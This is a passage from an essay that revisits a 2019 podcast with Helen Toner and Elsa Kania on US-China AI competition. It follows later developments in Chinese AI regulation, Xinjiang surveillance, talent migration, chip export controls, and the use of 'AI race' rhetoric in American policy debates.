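A contract also doesn't show that a system works or that soldiers use it. CNAS's *Red Lines* judged China's leading models good enough to help with intelligence analysis and planning operations, but found that their energy use and slow responses had kept the PLA from deploying them widely. Kania similarly saw many experiments but little AI in service in 2019.

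### Principles, rules and Xinjiang

Conn opened the interview with the Beijing AI Principles, which seemed to her among the strongest she had seen. A Beijing research institute had released them in May 2019 with support from China's science ministry, promising AI that would serve humanity and respect privacy. Kania was glad to see the discussion but felt "cognitive dissonance" because of what was happening in Xinjiang. Police there were using facial recognition that singled out ethnic minorities, and the state held perhaps a million or more Uyghurs in detention. Toner pointed out that official approval came with no way to enforce the principles. Both thought that ethics codes from American companies could have the same weakness.

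The non-binding principles of 2019 were a poor guide to Chinese regulation, because China has since passed rules with legal force. From 2022 its internet regulator required companies to register algorithms that might sway public opinion and to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. They require a security assessment for services offered to the public that might influence opinion, and oblige providers to uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The United States had no comparable federal law when these rules took effect.

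Toner and Kania's deeper complaint still stands, because the new rules mainly bind companies and often strengthen censorship. Facial recognition rules from 2025 discourage businesses from making face scans the only way to prove identity, but they allow cameras in public places where the state decides public security requires them.

Kania compared surveillance in Beijing to air pollution, everywhere and impossible for an ordinary person to escape, although she didn't think the system was perfect yet. Later evidence justifies her alarm. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups might amount to crimes against humanity. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning an account, probably connected to a Chinese government body, whose user had asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal to track Uyghurs' travel by comparing transport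 bookings with police records. The proposal is evidence that someone wanted to extend this kind of policing with newer tools, though not that they had a working system.

Toner wanted researchers abroad who had Chinese partners to know about Xinjiang and to have better information about which institutions were involved, because work on computer vision or speech recognition can be used by a hospital or a police state.

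### Talent

Kania expected talent to be the "critical determinant" of the competition. She thought China was still short of skilled people but noted that its education ministry was working on the problem. America's advantage was that students and scholars from around the world wanted to go there, and both speakers feared that politics threatened this.

American policy has since moved mostly in the direction Toner and Kania feared. In May 2020 President Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to military-civil fusion. President Biden kept that restriction but made some visas easier for AI specialists to get. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Toner told Wiblin that deterring skilled immigrants and cutting science funding were among the administration's most damaging policies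 for American competitiveness. She said immigrants make up at least 30 or 40 percent of the American high-tech workforce on most counts and have founded about half of the top start-ups. The Next Web, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports an 89 percent fall in the migration of AI talent to the United States.

More open borders would not have attracted many of the people behind DeepSeek to the United States. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced about 200 researchers credited on the company's main papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Talent mattered as much as Kania said, but China had become much better at training its own. She had urged the United States to improve its schools as well as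 its immigration system, and DeepSeek makes her advice about schools look more important.

### The missing subject: chips

Before the podcast, Toner and Kania had disagreed about a Chinese semiconductor fund. Kania and Gregory Allen had cited the $150 billion fund as evidence that the state could advance strategic industries. Zwetsloot and colleagues, including Toner, replied that the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung had spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone. They added that China's grand science projects had sometimes diverted money from good laboratories to well-connected ones. On the podcast, Toner similarly advised against imagining the Chinese government as a "well-oiled machine".

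She had good reason for that advice. By 2025 she described subsidies of hundreds of billions of dollars to an industry that still couldn't meet China's own demand. She told Wiblin that Huawei's most impressive AI chips relied on parts it had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a front company, despite American restrictions.

Neither speaker raised chips as a constraint on China in the podcast itself. This was the episode's biggest omission, and Toner's own argument about data suggested that chips would matter. AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games because it used computation to create its own, so a country that replaces collected data with synthetic data needs more compute.

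Toner and Kania left out chips even though they knew about China's weakness there. China admitted in the plan they discussed that it lacked high-end chips. CSET was already studying the subject in 2019, and that year it found that China depended on others most for the machines that make advanced chips. A few months after the podcast, Kania told Gady that AI would spread quickly but "depends upon that constraint of 'compute'", which made advances in semiconductors strategically important.

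The shortage of compute at Chinese labs is now central to most accounts of why they trail American ones. Brookings attributes the shortage to both export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire concluded that China was becoming more reliant on American technology just to stay six to eight months behind. Toner's closing advice to listeners in 2019 was to watch talent and repression, and it didn't mention hardware.

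## How race rhetoric hardened after 2019, and its effects

Before 2016, a Google search for "AI arms race" returned fewer than 300 results. By November 2018, when Zwetsloot and colleagues reviewed Lee's book in Foreign Affairs, it returned more than 50,000. They warned that a return to a Cold War mindset could lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early or unintentionally spread dangerous capabilities. They thought this would probably harm national security. But they didn't oppose competition, and wanted the United States to fund basic research and stop illicit technology transfers.

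Kania also worried that arms-race talk distracted from economic growth. But on the Future of Life Institute podcast, she and Toner spent more time arguing that the term was inaccurate than that it was dangerous. The main exception was privacy, where Toner warned Western companies against giving up their values to keep up with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg had already made the argument that worried her, telling the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Most of the evidence of harm since then concerns arguments like Zuckerberg's rather than weapons.

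### From a commission to an action plan

In late 2019 Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, said in a televised debate that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". Pascal and Hwang (2019) replied that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up and Eric Schmidt chaired, made race rhetoric official in March 2021. Its *Final Report* urged the government to "organize to win" the competition. The commissioners also rejected Kania's favourite comparison, writing that AI was "not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity". They thought AI was bigger than that, and that its advances build on themselves and favour whoever moves first. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work described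 China as already a peer in many areas of AI.

Yet much of the commission's programme was in line with Toner and Kania's views. The commission wanted better schools and easier immigration for skilled workers, and Schmidt and Work called the lack of skilled people the government's most conspicuous AI deficit. Policymakers can therefore use race language to argue for openness as well as for restrictions.

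The commission also wanted a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year, though AI remained a small part of the defence budget.

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips. In a speech quoted by CSIS, a Washington think tank, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the old policy had been to stay "a couple of generations ahead", but the new one was to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Only the year before, the NSCAI had asked for a lead of at least two generations in chips. Unlike a fixed margin, the new goal gives officials no point at which they can decide they have done enough.

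ChatGPT came out the following month. Transformer reports that senior officials grew more concerned about AGI, and that many in Washington came to believe it might arrive soon and suddenly and give its first owner lasting dominance. Two widely read essays made this case in 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a group of democracies build powerful AI quickly while denying their rivals chips, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for political reform. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests in such infrastructure and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

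DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. He had the comparison backwards, since China already had binding rules on generative AI, while Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe the order's demands on AI companies as basic safety reporting.

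The White House published its AI Action Plan that July under the title "Winning the Race", and opened it by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, observed that the government now treated AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

### Withholding chips and selling them

Under the 2022 rules, sellers needed a licence for any chip that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition exempted chips for games consoles but covered those that companies link by the thousand to train large models. Officials intended to refuse nearly all applications. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the rules also cut China off from the software for designing such chips, the machines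 for making them and the parts for building those machines. Blocking only the chips would have given Chinese chip designers a captive market.

CSIS traces the policy to the failure of a narrower one. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, which then obtained them through shell companies. If officials can't keep chips from the army while allowing sales to other Chinese buyers, they have to stop all sales. This argument relies only on the army's ability to buy through front companies, so it could hold even if military-civil fusion works less well than Peter Thiel supposed.

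The Trump administration also used "winning" to defend selling chips abroad. In May 2025, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" to justify exporting advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. By September the administration had moved ahead with plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes Amodei calling such sales "mortgaging our future as a country". AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but saw a benefit in having the world build on American technology.

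A disagreement about AGI lay behind the reversal. If the first country to build AGI gains a decisive lead, every chip sold to China brings China closer to that lead. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed imminent AGI as a "distraction". In his view, it makes more sense to spread American products as widely as possible so that other countries come to depend on them. This is much closer to Kania's view that AI matters through its use across an economy. The administration, or at least some of its officials, stopped treating AGI as the finish line but continued to call the competition a race.

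China then told its companies not to buy the Nvidia chips that Washington had been arguing about. Toner suspected this was a bargaining position. She told 80,000 Hours that if it was, it seemed to be working, because the American debate had moved towards letting China buy the chips.

### CSET's part in the controls

Toner's own think tank helped to bring about the export controls. Transformer, citing a report in WIRED, traces the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who was CSET's founding director and a member of the NSCAI, as well as Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House advisers. (Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and once employed Toner.)

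In her 2025 interview, Toner defended controls on chip-making machines, which CSET had picked out in 2019 because China could neither make the most advanced ones nor buy them elsewhere. The best known is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips and is made by only one company, in the Netherlands. Toner judges any export control by what the buyer will do instead. A ban on selling light bulbs, for example, would fail because dozens of other countries make them. She considered it "strategically very solid" to restrict sales of the chip-making machines, which slows China's efforts to make its own advanced chips and so keeps it dependent on American ones.

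She was less sure about controls on the chips themselves, largely because officials kept changing their reasons. They first cited military uses and human rights abuses, but drones use small chips, and facial recognition doesn't need a giant data centre. Later they said the aim was to stop China from building the most advanced AI systems, which she thought did make sense. Sacks then defined winning as market share, and she called the shifting "almost rug pulling". She also regretted that the argument over chips had drawn attention away from chipmaking machines, where she thought the government had enforced its rules poorly and granted too many licences.

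Toner thought that people who follow AI but not China tend to exaggerate how much the controls themselves worsened the rivalry. Beijing had assumed since at least 2015 that the United States would cut it off, and American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei during the first Trump administration seemed to confirm this. She guessed that the controls on machines had added little to the hostility and the controls on chips somewhat more.

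Toner could reject the arms-race narrative and support such controls without contradicting herself, because she had never objected to competing. But people who already believe in a race are the easiest to persuade that China should be kept dependent, and those who design the controls don't choose how politicians defend them.

### An argument against regulation

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that one danger of regulating AI was that it could slow American industry so much that China, or someone else, would progress faster. Toner, Xiao and Ding responded in Foreign Affairs the next month. They estimated that Chinese language models were years behind, and gave two other reasons why American rules would not put China ahead.

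One reason was that Chinese companies already worked under much heavier rules. They had to "dispel rumors" that people spread with their products, and a draft regulation would have made them check the truth of their training data. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine might recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The other reason was that Chinese developers mostly reproduced and adjusted foreign research, so they would probably slow down if the leading foreign developers did.

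The estimate of the gap soon went out of date, but the point about Chinese rules has held up better, though in an unexpected way. Chinese companies nearly caught up with their American rivals despite being more heavily regulated, which suggests that regulation needn't prevent fast progress. The comparison isn't exact, because China's rules mostly concern what publicly available AI services may say, and Beijing softened the draft before adopting it. The slipstream argument also keeps some force as long as Chinese developers train on American models' answers.

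Companies still cited the race with China to argue against regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were. Concern about China may have influenced him, but his explanation gives no evidence of it.

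The influence is easier to see in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators at a May 2025 hearing, Republican Ted Cruz saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and Democrat Maria Cantwell saying that "we want to win against China". Altman asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In its suggestions for the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI and its rivals have an obvious interest in such proposals. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government, which one official concluded was a sales pitch.

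But appeals to the race don't always persuade lawmakers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Cruz had championed the moratorium partly as a way to beat China. People can also believe in a race without favoring deregulation. Amodei, one of the most prominent believers, has asked for both tighter chip controls and stronger safety rules.

It is hard to say how much the race framing changes minds, because most of the evidence shows only that people use it. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reviews the academic and policy literature and lists critics' charges, including that the narrative exaggerates Chinese abilities and serves the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors. A literature review can't show whether hearing about China changes how a senator or a voter judges a bill. But Samm Sacks, a China specialist at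 the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

### A self-fulfilling prophecy?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the greatest danger is that the race narrative becomes self-fulfilling. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that race rhetoric, like a real race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his more recent conclusion that the idea of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A longer statement of the same case, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), adds that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real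 race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

The prophecy would fulfil itself in stages, without anyone having to act irrationally. American leaders announce that they are racing for permanent dominance. Chinese leaders, who may have had other plans for AI, conclude that they can't risk letting the United States get there alone, and start their own programme. Americans then cite that programme as proof that they were right.

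Parts of this are plausible. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant there said that its opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. That is one second-hand remark, but it fits the argument. But the AI Plus plan that China published a month later did not mention AGI, so the prophecy had not come true by then. The talk of "fierce international competition" in the five-year plan of March 2026 might be an early sign of it. It might equally be a response to the chip controls, which would have hurt Chinese companies however the Americans had described them.

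"Fiction" is also too strong a word for the competition. DeepSeek openly aims to build AGI, and according to Toner's colleagues at CSET, the Chinese state supports several routes to it.

Chinese experts who argue for cooperation now meet suspicion in Washington too. On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scholars, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Xue called the race "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" where the two countries could cooperate on safety. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, objected that both men had government ties, and Xue does advise China's State Council. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, reported that the tech industry's allies attacked Sanders for hosting them. By then some people were also blaming Chinese propaganda for local opposition to data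 centres.

The suspicion had some basis. Rosen's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (2026) cites an OpenAI report from June which found that China-linked influence operations were targeting American debates on AI. OpenAI has a stake because it needs data centres, but it could see how these accounts had used its models. Showing that propaganda caused the opposition, however, would require evidence that it reached and persuaded the people who turned up at town meetings.

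Those who believe in the race explain the harder language more simply, saying that China became more capable and behaved worse. CSIS lists trade-secret theft, export-control evasion and the abuses in Xinjiang among the causes of the 2022 rules. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked at a hearing why Beijing was so desperate for American chips if AI was not transformative. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes his conclusion that the United States must keep a "decisive lead".

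Chinese conduct explains much of the change, but the timing matches China's AI capability less well. The NSCAI issued its warning in 2021 and Sullivan demanded the largest possible lead in 2022, when Chinese language models were still well behind. DeepSeek's success in 2025 gave Americans a better reason for alarm. But in June 2026, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* played recent clips in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". American officials seem to speak of a race whether they think China is close behind or far behind.

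### Talking to China

Even the NSCAI had wanted some diplomacy, advising the government to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision, which is still one of the few agreements the two governments have reached on AI.

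The first official talks between the US and China on the subject, in Geneva earlier that year, achieved little. Toner said that the Americans sent some of their best technical people, while the Chinese sent diplomats who specialised in the United States and knew almost nothing about AI. She put much of the blame for the lack of negotiations on China, which tends to expect something in return for attending talks. American diplomats also remember a 2015 deal in which Xi promised that China would stop stealing companies' trade secrets. China is generally thought to have resumed within months. But Toner also said that the two governments had little to negotiate about, because neither had decided whether AGI was possible soon or whether it would be dangerous.

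In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States and China were considering official discussions on AI, with Bessent leading the US side. Bessent had just written that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

Some people who once urged speed have since called for slowing down. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of frontier AI development, and Altman backed him. This is less of a reversal for Amodei than it looks, because a country can slow down more safely if its rival is short of chips. Someone who wants the United States to slow down therefore has a reason to oppose selling chips to China.
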